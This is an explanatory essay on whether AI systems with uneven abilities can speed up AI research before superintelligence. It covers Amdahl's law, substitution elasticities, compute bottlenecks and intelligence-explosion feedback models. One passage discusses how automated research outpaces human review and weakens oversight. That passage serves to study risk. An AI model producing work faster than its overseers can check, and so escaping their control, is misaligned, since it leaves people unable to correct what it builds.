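# Can AI with uneven abilities speed up AI research before superintelligence?

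## The question and the ideas it rests on

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do the scientific and engineering work that produces better AI systems. It was a thought experiment for decades but is now ordinary practice at the companies that build the leading models. At Anthropic, one of those companies, the share of approved code written by AI systems rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, as Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

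But writing code is only part of research. No AI system that a company has publicly disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor, as Sarma, Steratore and colleagues note in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026), a paper from the policy institute RAND. So today's systems do some of the job very well and the rest poorly or not at all. The question is whether they can still hasten the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, or whether a large speed-up has to wait until those gaps close.

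### The work of building an AI system

Suppose a team at an AI company wonders whether a model would learn more from the same text if it were trained on the simpler documents first. Someone has to think of this idea and judge it a better bet than the dozens of others competing for the same staff and compute (computing power, measured in chips and hours on them).

Next the team designs an experiment. In a training run, computers repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of data. This can take three months or more for the biggest models, so the team plans small runs first. It might pick three model sizes and train each one twice, once on documents in random order and once on the same documents sorted by difficulty. It also has to choose a way to compare the resulting models, usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Finally,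 it has to decide how big a difference would count as more than luck, which probably means repeating each run from several random starting points.

The next step is engineering. Someone writes the code that rates documents for difficulty and feeds them to the model in the new order, starts the runs, watches for crashes and fixes bugs. Bugs that crash the program are easier to find than those that don't. For example, the sorting code could drop every long document without crashing. The two models would then have learned from different texts, making the comparison invalid.

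Suppose sorting helps the smallest model a good deal, the middle one a little and the largest not at all. The benefit may fade with size, which would rule the idea out for large models, or the difficulty rating may suit only small models and need improving. Finding out would take another week of experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas rather than to train or run finished models. Deciding whether to run the extra tests or stop takes research judgement, which people in the field often call research taste. If the idea survives, the team includes it in the next full training run with many other changes, tests the finished model and picks a new question.

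This chain, from choosing the question to deciding what comes next, is the AI research pipeline. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025, divides the work between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and allocate compute. Engineers write the code, keep experiments running, fix bugs and improve efficiency. The report also ranks the work roughly from easiest to hardest to automate: software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and finally strategy and leadership. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for the last two categories. This gap matters because they also expected that evidence of progress in those categories might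 not appear until shortly before AI could do everything.

### Good's argument and Cotra's question

The idea that machines might take over this work is older than any of the methods in the example. Irving John Good, an early computer scientist, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design a still better one, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

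Good's argument depends mostly on its first premise, which assumes a machine that is better than everyone at everything. Such a machine would not get stuck at any stage of the research pipeline. A machine that writes superb code but chooses mediocre research questions does not satisfy the premise, so the argument can't be used to predict how it would affect the pace of research.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, took up that case in *AIs accelerating AI research* (2023). She thought the popular picture was too all-or-nothing. In that picture, humans do all the research and progress climbs steadily until a superintelligence takes over all of it and progress takes off. The language models of 2023 could not take over AI research, but they could write code, suggest experiments and help with bugs, and she knew of one researcher who put off coding for six hours because ChatGPT was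 down. If each generation of models takes over a bit more of the work, each makes the next somewhat quicker to build, and the acceleration begins well before any single system can do the whole job. She asked how much of the acceleration would come before AI could do all the research by itself and how much after, but did not try to answer in that post.

Experts still disagree. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced systems and the other expecting slower progress and an early plateau. Each camp could also explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other. If AI takes over more tasks, the first camp sees a sign that rapid progress will continue, while the second suspects that those tasks were the easy ones to specify and check, and that progress will soon stall.

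### Three thresholds and two intervals

Cotra's question needs some fixed points along the way, and three will do.

Partial automation means that AI does some stages or tasks of the pipeline and people do the rest. The leading companies have passed this point. Much of the work now goes to agents, which are AI models that can use tools to run a command, read the output and carry on for many steps without a person approving each one. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures, which show that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. People still matter a great deal for the rest. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a November post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that outside reviewers had concluded AI could not yet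 make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Full automation means that AI can carry out every stage without human work, though not necessarily well. A fully automated lab could think of the document-sorting idea, test it, interpret the results and adopt or drop it, and still choose its questions less wisely than the company's best scientist. It might make up for this by doing more research. Chan and colleagues estimate that the compute of one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, where such companies now employ thousands. But their figure assumes systems that have reached expert level and cost about as much to run as today's. A million researchers with poor judgement would be less useful, since they would all share the same limited compute for experiments and could waste it on badly chosen ones.

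Superintelligence is a much wider standard than either, because it covers nearly all intellectual work, and AI research is only one part of that. A system could run the whole research pipeline and still be unremarkable at biology or diplomacy. Participants in the 2025 workshop disagreed about how far skill at AI research would carry over to other fields. Some thought it obviously would, while others thought each new field would need its own expensive data or slow trial and error.

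AI could therefore speed up AI research before superintelligence in either of two periods. The first runs from now until full automation. People still do part of the work, so the size of the speed-up depends on how much they have left to do and how much that work delays everything else. The second starts at full automation and lasts as long as the system is worse than the best people at some stages. No step has to wait for a human, but the system may waste compute on bad experiments or pursue results that an experienced scientist would have distrusted. This second period could last years, or almost no time if AI surpasses the best humans at the last skill it acquires almost as soon as it acquires it.

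### Jagged capability

AI systems have a jagged profile of abilities, far above people at some tasks and below them at others that people find about equally hard. If AI improved evenly, neither interval would be very interesting, because a system at 60% of human level in everything would be a weak assistant at every task.

Ethan Mollick and his co-authors coined the phrase "jagged frontier" for this pattern in 2023, as he recalls in *The Shape of AI*. Their evidence was a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. One AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) called the pattern "model spikiness".

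AI research has plenty of examples. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working alone found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts did. Yet GPT-6, a leading model from OpenAI, fails some of the company's own research debugging tasks, which experienced people can finish in hours or days. Most people would have guessed the reverse, but the pattern does seem to have some order. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for science, finds that current systems are strong on structured tasks with clear feedback, such as fixing a well-described software fault. They are worse at designing meaningful experiments, reproducing methods that the original paper left vague, and judging whether a result matters. In the document-sorting example, an agent might write the sorting code in minutes but never check where the long documents went.

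A high average score does not remove this problem. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes performance as having "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error, and argues that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use productively if nobody can tell where the holes are. If a research lab's staff know that agents misread a certain kind of result, they can give that job to a person, but if they don't know, the resulting errors can affect the next model they build.

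In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner argues that we should expect AI capabilities to stay extremely uneven. If she is right, the intervals before superintelligence could be long, which would make what happens in them more important.

### What exactly goes faster

People who say that AI "speeds up research" may be making any of three claims, and the numbers attached to them differ enormously.

The narrowest meaning of "speed up" is that a task takes less time than it would without AI. One successful machine learning researcher at the 2025 workshop said that on well-chosen tasks, AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. That is a speed-up of several times, but only for tasks he had picked because AI was good at them.

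A second claim is that AI helps a researcher get more done, compared with the same person's useful output over a whole week or month without AI. If an engineer spends two hours of an eight-hour day writing code and AI makes the coding four times faster, the same day's work takes six and a half hours. The task speed-up is 4, but the researcher speed-up is about 1.2. Counting finished tasks can overstate the researcher speed-up, because people start doing less useful tasks that they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as making forty charts in a morning.

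The broadest claim is that AI speeds up AI progress as a whole, meaning that models' capabilities improve more per month than they would have without AI's help. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why this speed-up should be much smaller than the speed-up of researchers. Better algorithms depend on compute for testing ideas as well as on researchers' labour, and they are only one of two ingredients in more capable models, the other being training compute. Improvements also get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. She estimates that doubling overall progress would take perhaps a tenfold speed-up of researchers, but calls the number very uncertain. She compares a tenfold speed-up to a researcher living through ten working days for every calendar day, rather than to a team of ten, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

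In informal polls, Anthropic's staff guessed that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. But the evaluation nonprofit METR, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that the company as a whole was progressing at about twice its earlier pace. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because individual gains do not add up to a company-wide acceleration.

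Even a solid measurement of a company's overall progress doesn't show how much of it came from AI. Researchers can compare this year with an earlier one, but the company may also have bought more chips or hired more people in between. To isolate AI's contribution, they would need to compare the company with itself in the same year, with the same chips and staff but no AI help. Nobody can observe that version of the company, so every estimate of AI's contribution to overall progress depends partly on a model of what would have happened without AI.

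### Why the timing matters

If AI speeds up AI research early, people will have less time than they were counting on. Toner and colleagues describe two ways in which automating AI research raises the risks of AI. It leaves people less time to notice and respond to new capabilities, and it weakens their control over the research, because there is more output to check and less of it is easy for humans to follow. Control can weaken before research is fully automated. If agents produce a thousand changes a week and a reviewer reads only a hundred, the reviewer is still formally in charge but has not checked most of the work.

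Outsiders may also find out late about any speed-up. Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the leading labs do not systematically report how much of their research AI does or how much compute its experiments receive.

A reasonable reply is that AI can speed up safety research too. Chan and colleagues accept this, and think defences might keep pace with threats in largely digital fields such as computer security. They are more worried about defences that depend on slow work in the physical world. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. Jaggedness is a further worry because, if AI is best at work with clear feedback, it will probably do more to raise models' scores than to work out whether the models can be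 trusted, which is much harder to score.

Institutions have the least room to speed up. If a safety law takes two years to draft and pass, it is two years of AI progress out of date when it passes. If the pace of progress doubles over those two years, the law is out of date by what would have been four years of progress at the old pace.

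## Theory: how much speed-up partial automation allows

Amdahl's law is a rule from computer architecture for how much faster a program runs when engineers speed up only part of it. The same arithmetic works for research that AI only partly automates. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes a share f of the work go s times faster. That share now takes 100 × f/s days, while the rest still takes 100 × (1 − f) days. Dividing the old length by the new one gives the speed-up of the whole project:

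speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does half the work of a 100-day project ten times faster, the project takes 50 + 5 = 55 days, a speed-up of 1.8. If AI does nine-tenths of the work ten times faster, the project takes 10 + 9 = 19 days, a speed-up of 5.3. Even if AI does its nine-tenths instantly, the other 10 days remain, so the speed-up can't exceed 10. When AI does a fraction f of the work, the maximum speed-up is 1/(1 − f). *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025), an essay on AI and science, applies this limit to scientific progress in general. In its example, AI speeds up 40% of the work 90-fold, and the whole gets done only about 65% faster.

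Speed and breadth have similar effects in the formula. If AI does 90% of a lab's work at 10 times the original speed, the overall speed-up is 5.3. Raising AI's speed on those tasks to 100 times the original, or extending AI to 99% of the work at 10 times the original speed, increases the overall speed-up to 9.2. Making both changes increases it to 50. The overall speed-up is therefore limited both for a jagged system that is extremely fast but has persistent gaps and for a system that can do nearly everything at a modest speed.

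Amdahl's law also assumes that AI doesn't change the remaining work. If people need five extra days to check what the agents did, the 19-day project takes 24 days and the speed-up falls from 5.3 to 4.2. Economists argue most about the other assumption, that the project needs every task in the same proportions as before.

### When tasks can replace one another

Real projects can partly replace one input with another. For example, a team could spend less time working out the best way to sort its training documents and have agents try twenty ways instead. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, σ is the percentage by which a cost-conscious lab raises its use of the cheaper input relative to the other. At σ = 0, the lab uses inputs in fixed proportions, like a baker who needs one tin per loaf. Below 1, the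 inputs are complements, so plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other only up to a point. Above 1, they are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for having almost none of the other.

If σ is the same for every pair of tasks, and researchers can move their time freely between tasks, Amdahl's law becomes

speed-up = ((1 − f) + f × s^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

Setting σ to 0 gives the original formula. For σ below 1, the second term approaches zero as s grows, which leaves a ceiling of 1/(1 − f) raised to the power 1/(1 − σ). Tadepalli (2026) derives this ceiling for AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. When the elasticity σ is 0.5, the ceiling is the square of Amdahl's, so a ceiling of 10 becomes 100.

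| Elasticity σ | Half the work, 10 times faster | Half the work, unlimited speed | Nine-tenths of the work, 10 times faster | Nine-tenths of the work, unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 | 2 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 6.8 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 2.5 | 5.9 | 7.1 | about 370 |
| 1 | 3.2 | no ceiling | 7.9 | no ceiling |

Substitution raises the ceilings greatly, but it adds little to the speed-up when AI is only ten times faster than people. The elasticity therefore matters most in the later stages of partial automation, when AI is far faster at most of the work. Even then, getting near the ceiling takes a great deal of AI labour. With nine-tenths of tasks automated and an elasticity of 0.5, a speed-up of 50, half the ceiling, takes AI labour equal to 81 times the human staff under Tadepalli's formula.

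Nobody knows the right elasticity for tasks inside an AI lab. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from a model of AI automation by the research group Epoch AI, and notes that similar models use between 0.5 and 0.67. Those values are based on economy-wide estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, and AI research could be quite different. He allows for anything from 0 to 0.83. With nine-tenths of tasks automated, the ceiling over that range runs from 10 to about 760,000, so we can't work out how high it is without better data.

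### Brilliance at a few tasks

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by the economist Benjamin Jones, models how AI affects research in general. In the model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress. A lab splits a fixed budget between people and machines to make progress as fast as possible.

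Jones describes bottlenecks by the kind of average that combines the output of many tasks into progress. If two equally important tasks both start at an output of 1 and AI raises one without limit, their ordinary average also rises without limit, but their harmonic average, which gives more weight to low values, stays below 2. Amdahl's law is a harmonic average of component speeds. In Jones's model the lab also moves money towards bottlenecks, so a harmonic average of task outputs corresponds to the 0.5 row of the table above, rather than the zero row.

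Jones's evidence for using the harmonic average comes from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They looked at hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found bottlenecks in all of them, with the median field close to the harmonic average. But they studied how differences between the people on a team affected the result, and machines may combine with people differently. Jones also points to computers in economics. Inverting one large matrix takes his computer a minute and would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly that much.

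He then calculates how much extreme AI would speed up progress. He assumes that machines start with half of the tasks and a third of research spending, which is roughly the non-labour share in American and OECD data. If machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress would go 2.25 times faster. If only half of those tasks were suited to AI, because the others need things like microscopes and particle accelerators, it would go 1.44 times faster. If machines were infinitely productive at all their tasks and also took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, progress would go 4 times faster. If they took over 90% of people's tasks, it would go 225 times faster.

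So a system that excels at only a few tasks speeds up research surprisingly little. Jones finds that for a tenfold acceleration, AI must take over at least about half of the human tasks, however good it is at them. Beyond that share, the required productivity gain falls quickly, from about 100-fold at 60% of human tasks to about 10-fold at 80%. A lab can therefore often gain more speed by improving AI at tasks it does badly than at tasks it already does well.

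Jones's multiples describe the initial jump in the pace of progress per dollar, before ideas get harder or easier to find. They aren't forecasts for AI companies, which divide their spending differently. He expects enormous gains in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, and modest gains where experiments take up much of the work. Nearly all AI research happens on computers, but much of it consists of waiting for experiments, so it has features of both kinds of field.

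### Redirecting research towards what AI does well

The main reply to these ceilings is that a lab can change what it works on. Suppose a lab splits its effort equally between improving training data and improving learning algorithms, and AI speeds up the data work 30 times but doesn't help with the algorithms. If every advance in data needed a matching advance in algorithms, Amdahl's law would cap the overall speed-up at 1/(0.5 + 0.5/30), or about 1.9 times. But if the two lines of research are interchangeable, so that either can improve the next model without the other, the lab makes 15.5 times as much progress even if nobody changes jobs, because half of its effort now produces 30 times as much. If everyone moves to the data work, the lab makes 30 times as much progress.

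Diminishing returns reduce the 30-fold gain. Moving everyone to the data work gives that line of research 60 times its old effective effort, and some of that effort will go into repeated or second-rate ideas. If doubling the effort on a line multiplies its progress by only 1.6, the lab's total gain is about 8-fold. If doubling multiplies it by 1.4, the gain is a little under 4-fold. Both are still well above 1.9.

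This reply is compatible with Jones's evidence, because his tasks can be steps within a project, whereas labs redirect effort between projects. Within a project, the elasticity of substitution between tasks may be very low, since more code can't make up for a missing research question. Two projects that both make models cheaper to train could still be near-perfect substitutes. A lab whose agents write code very well but choose research questions badly can favour projects that need a lot of code and few such choices.

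How far a lab can speed up its research through partial automation depends on what AI research is like. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways the speed-up could fail. Suppose training a model requires two processes, each accounting for half of the computing cost. If AI research makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by only about half, and further work on that process can save almost nothing. Progress speeds up while the process is improving and then stalls, which the paper calls a "growth spurt".

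Some lines of research also have little room for improvement. A kernel is a small program that carries out a basic calculation on a chip, and AI is well suited to improving kernels because a computer can time each new version and check that its answers are right. But if a kernel already uses half of the chip's capacity, even a perfect rewrite can only double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, as in making finished models run faster, and less with designing new model architectures, where checking takes far more. Past work has improved some other algorithms by factors of ten, a hundred or more, so a lab would gain more by working on those instead, if AI is any good at improving them.

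Redirection could also change the kind of progress made. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter for the rest of the economy. Research on easily checked problems might produce systems that keep improving at optimising code, without comparable gains in fields where good data are scarce. Such systems would speed up AI research while remaining far from superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues think that progress in narrow tasks might eventually spill over into tasks that are harder to check, but their model does not determine whether it would.

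I therefore expect redirecting research effort to raise the speed-up above the limit given by Amdahl's law for a time, and by more when a lab has many interchangeable lines of research with plenty left to discover.

However, AI tends to be best at work that a computer can test, and testing takes compute. A lab that replaces one scientist's careful choice with a thousand quick trials is then limited by experiment compute instead of judgement.

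### Experiment compute

AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment may still need hundreds of chips for a week. Experiments also use a large share of AI companies' chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments and other training that did not go directly into a public product. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists the need for such experiments among the strongest objections to the idea that software alone could make AI progress accelerate sharply.

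A shortage of chips is harder to get around than a shortage of people to do one kind of task, because researchers who no longer have to write code can help choose questions but can't supply computing power. Suppose a lab spends two-thirds of its research budget on compute and a third on labour, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5. If its compute stays fixed, even unlimited labour raises its research output to at most 1.5 times its original level. If the elasticity is above 1, more labour can raise output without limit.

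There are good reasons to expect that more thought can make up for limited compute, and good reasons to expect that it can't. With more thought, researchers can save compute by designing experiments better, dropping weak ideas early and testing on small models before large ones. But somebody eventually has to run an idea at scale to check that it works, and thinking can't replace that run.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from AI companies' past choices. The elasticity is the percentage by which compute per employee rose for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. They used 27 yearly observations of headcount, wages, compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period. If the companies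 responded by buying far more compute per employee, that suggests compute can substitute for labour.

Their baseline version measures research compute as the amount of calculation, and estimates an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58. On that estimate, the two are strong substitutes, and a large increase in the number of AI researchers could make up for a fixed supply of chips.

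The other version counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. This number is research compute divided by the compute needed to train a leading model, so it falls if compute per model grows faster than research compute. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that research uses researchers and near-frontier experiments in fixed proportions, so more researchers would add almost nothing without more of these experiments.

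The same history can support both results because a unit of compute got cheaper while a frontier-sized experiment got more expensive. Models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies shifted their spending towards compute throughout. If they were buying calculation, this suggests that they were replacing labour with compute as compute got cheaper. If they were buying large experiments, it suggests that they accepted the rising price because labour was a poor replacement.

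More efficient algorithms don't remove the bottleneck in the frontier version. If a discovery halves the compute that any training run needs, a lab can run twice as many experiments of a given size. But it can also train a model that would have taken twice the compute before, and it can run no more experiments near that new frontier than it could near the old one. As Chan and colleagues point out, the discovery makes research and training more efficient in the same proportion. Better extrapolation from small runs would help. If a lab could learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, it could do a thousand times as many useful experiments. Researchers already predict some results from very small models, and AI that got steadily better at this would ease the bottleneck even if large runs still needed as much compute.

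Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The 90% estimate for the same company and year implies that research compute was nine times training compute, although the two figures may define research differently. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a changing ratio could make both results wrong. The problem is worst for the frontier version, because a constant ratio means that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and that number is one of the two inputs whose effect they wanted to measure.

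The baseline has problems too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, its elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates substitutes from complements. With only the years from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49, but too uncertain to rule out a value below 1. They also note that if the baseline were right, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. This somewhat favours the frontier version, but 27 observations from four companies are weak evidence. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

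An experiment could give better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, and compare their progress. This would be expensive with human staff but cheaper with AI agents. An even cheaper option would be to ask the company's research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers would add little, and doubling the compute would add nearly as much as doubling both, compute is the bottleneck. It would also help to know whether experiments have had to grow along with the largest models, since Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ on this.

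### Training runs and other waits

Some delays would remain even with plenty of chips. Suppose a company needs six months to produce a new model, three for research and three for the final training run. If AI did all of the research instantly, the company could produce a model every three months, twice as fast as before. The largest training runs can take three months, so this limit is realistic.

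Chan and colleagues mention that the company could save time by further training an existing model instead of starting each one from scratch. It could also use more efficient training methods to finish sooner, but it would then give up the more capable model that a full-length run with those methods could have produced. Nobody knows how much time either approach could save.

*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, another of Forethought's rough research notes from 2025, estimates how much retraining would slow progress after full automation. In its spreadsheet model, retraining slows the acceleration but doesn't prevent it. The acceleration takes about three times as long with retraining as without it if the initial training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. With a 100-day initial run, the acceleration takes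 more than ten months unless the parameters are very extreme. During partial automation, training takes just as long, but human work fills more of the schedule, so training is a smaller part of the total delay.

Adding researchers, human or artificial, can't remove such waits. A training run is partly a chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before (Trammell 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*). More chips let a lab run more chains at once, but finishing a single chain sooner takes a technical advance such as faster chips. Research is also partly sequential, because the result of one experiment often determines which experiment is worth doing next.

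AI researchers also need to coordinate. A million of them are useful only if they can divide up the work, learn from each other's results and avoid all having the same idea. This should be easier in some ways for AI than for people, since copies of a model can start with the same knowledge, without months of onboarding, and share code and logs. But copies also share blind spots, and Trammell thinks a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

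The standard models leave out this limit because they assume that more research effort always speeds up progress by some constant proportion. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. At some group size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work. Researchers could then test how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

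## Theory: whether each improvement brings the next one sooner

If AI tools double the pace of research at a lab and then stop improving, a generation of models that would have taken a year takes six months, and so does every generation after it. The speed-up compounds if each generation makes research faster than the last one did. Successive generations might then take six, four and a half, and three and a half months.

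Whether each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner depends on two opposing effects. Better AI gives a lab more and better research labour. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. People who study AI progress weigh these effects with an equation that economists already used for other technologies.

### The feedback equation

Chan and colleagues write it as

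dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, including algorithms, data and training methods. dA/dt is how fast that quality improves. E is effective research labour, the number of human and artificial researchers adjusted for their skill and speed. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the rate of improvement. If λ is 0.5, doubling the labour multiplies the rate by only about 1.4, perhaps because people duplicate each other's work.

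The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate of software quality:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

If β is 1 and the staff stays the same, the growth rate of software quality halves each time quality doubles. A lab that relies on people must then keep hiring to maintain its pace. Steady progress has usually taken ever more research effort elsewhere too, and Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence of this in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

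Full automation changes this because better software adds researchers. If a software improvement halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. Effective labour is then proportional to software quality, or E = kA, where k is a constant. Chan and colleagues use the same relationship for improvements that make models more capable rather than reduce the compute needed to run them. This requires the further assumption that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain in capability, which they call potentially questionable.

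Substituting kA for E gives

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as the software improves if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* expresses this condition as whether doubling research effort, with the same chips, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If it does, the better algorithms double the number of AI researchers again, and the cycle repeats.

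The table shows how long successive doublings of software quality take if β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 months | 7.4 months | 9.1 months | 11.2 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.4 | 6 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 months | 2.6 months |

Even if r is below 1, full automation could bring a large one-off speed-up, because a lab could suddenly run far more AI researchers than it has human ones. Progress would jump and then gradually slow down.

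### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

In an example from Chan and colleagues, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings.

For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double the efficiency of training. They round up to nine doublings and add the lengths together:

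4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This calculation starts at full automation but at today's pace, so it leaves out any initial jump from the new researchers. If the pace doubled on the first day, the 17 months would become eight and a half. The calculation also assumes that compute, data and slow training runs never limit progress.

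The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but the time it takes to reach a tenfold pace is very sensitive to the gap between λ and β. If λ were 1.11 instead of 1.40, r would still be above 1, but reaching a tenfold pace would take about five years. If both exponents were half as large, r would be unchanged, but reaching that pace would take about 32 months.

If the doublings kept getting shorter by the same proportion, infinitely many of them would fit into about 19 months, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues accept that the equation breaks down at such extremes, and Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth of this kind also requires the time taken by each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. Software must also eventually reach physical limits, where r falls below 1. Nobody knows how far away those limits are. In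 *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that the room for improvement beyond the efficiency of human brains equals four to ten years of progress at the recent rate, but that range is largely a guess.

### Estimating r from past progress

Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ and β separately. When software quality grows at a steady rate, that rate equals r times the growth rate of research labour. If quality doubled every year while labour doubled every two years, r would be 2.

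Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this kind of comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using estimates of how quickly AI software had become more efficient. For image recognition, the compute needed to train a system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. For language models, training efficiency doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, not counting improvements made after the main training run. The cost of running language models halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, but cheaper hardware and lower profit margins explain part of that fall.

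Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of both training and running language models doubles about every six months. They then compared software progress in several fields with growth in the number of human researchers, and concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which would put r above 1.

The estimates behind the 17-month calculation come from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. They used historical data from three fields of AI research and measured labour by counting the different authors who had published in each field. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but Chan and colleagues report 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, so even if the method is sound, the data don't settle whether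 progress would accelerate or fade.

Counting authors can also give the wrong growth rate for labour. Suppose the number of authors in a field doubled every two years, but the number of people whose work contributed to it, including those in neighbouring fields, doubled every year. An r estimated at 2 from author counts should then have been 1. The estimate could just as easily be too low, if the number of contributors grew more slowly than the number of authors.

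Compute is a bigger problem because it grew rapidly over the same years. Some of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates may have come from larger experiments. Suppose the measured r is 1.4, but experiment compute grew as fast as labour and produced half the progress. Then r for labour alone would be 0.7, and progress would fade if the chip supply stopped growing. This correction would be too large if extra labour can replace compute, but Whitfill and Wu could not settle whether it can.

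Some algorithms also bring large gains only in large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a lot when training compute is plentiful, but its gains are fairly small when compute is scarce. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms raise a model's capabilities only up to a limit set by its training compute. AI researchers could keep inventing better algorithms after that, but the lab would need more chips to benefit from them.

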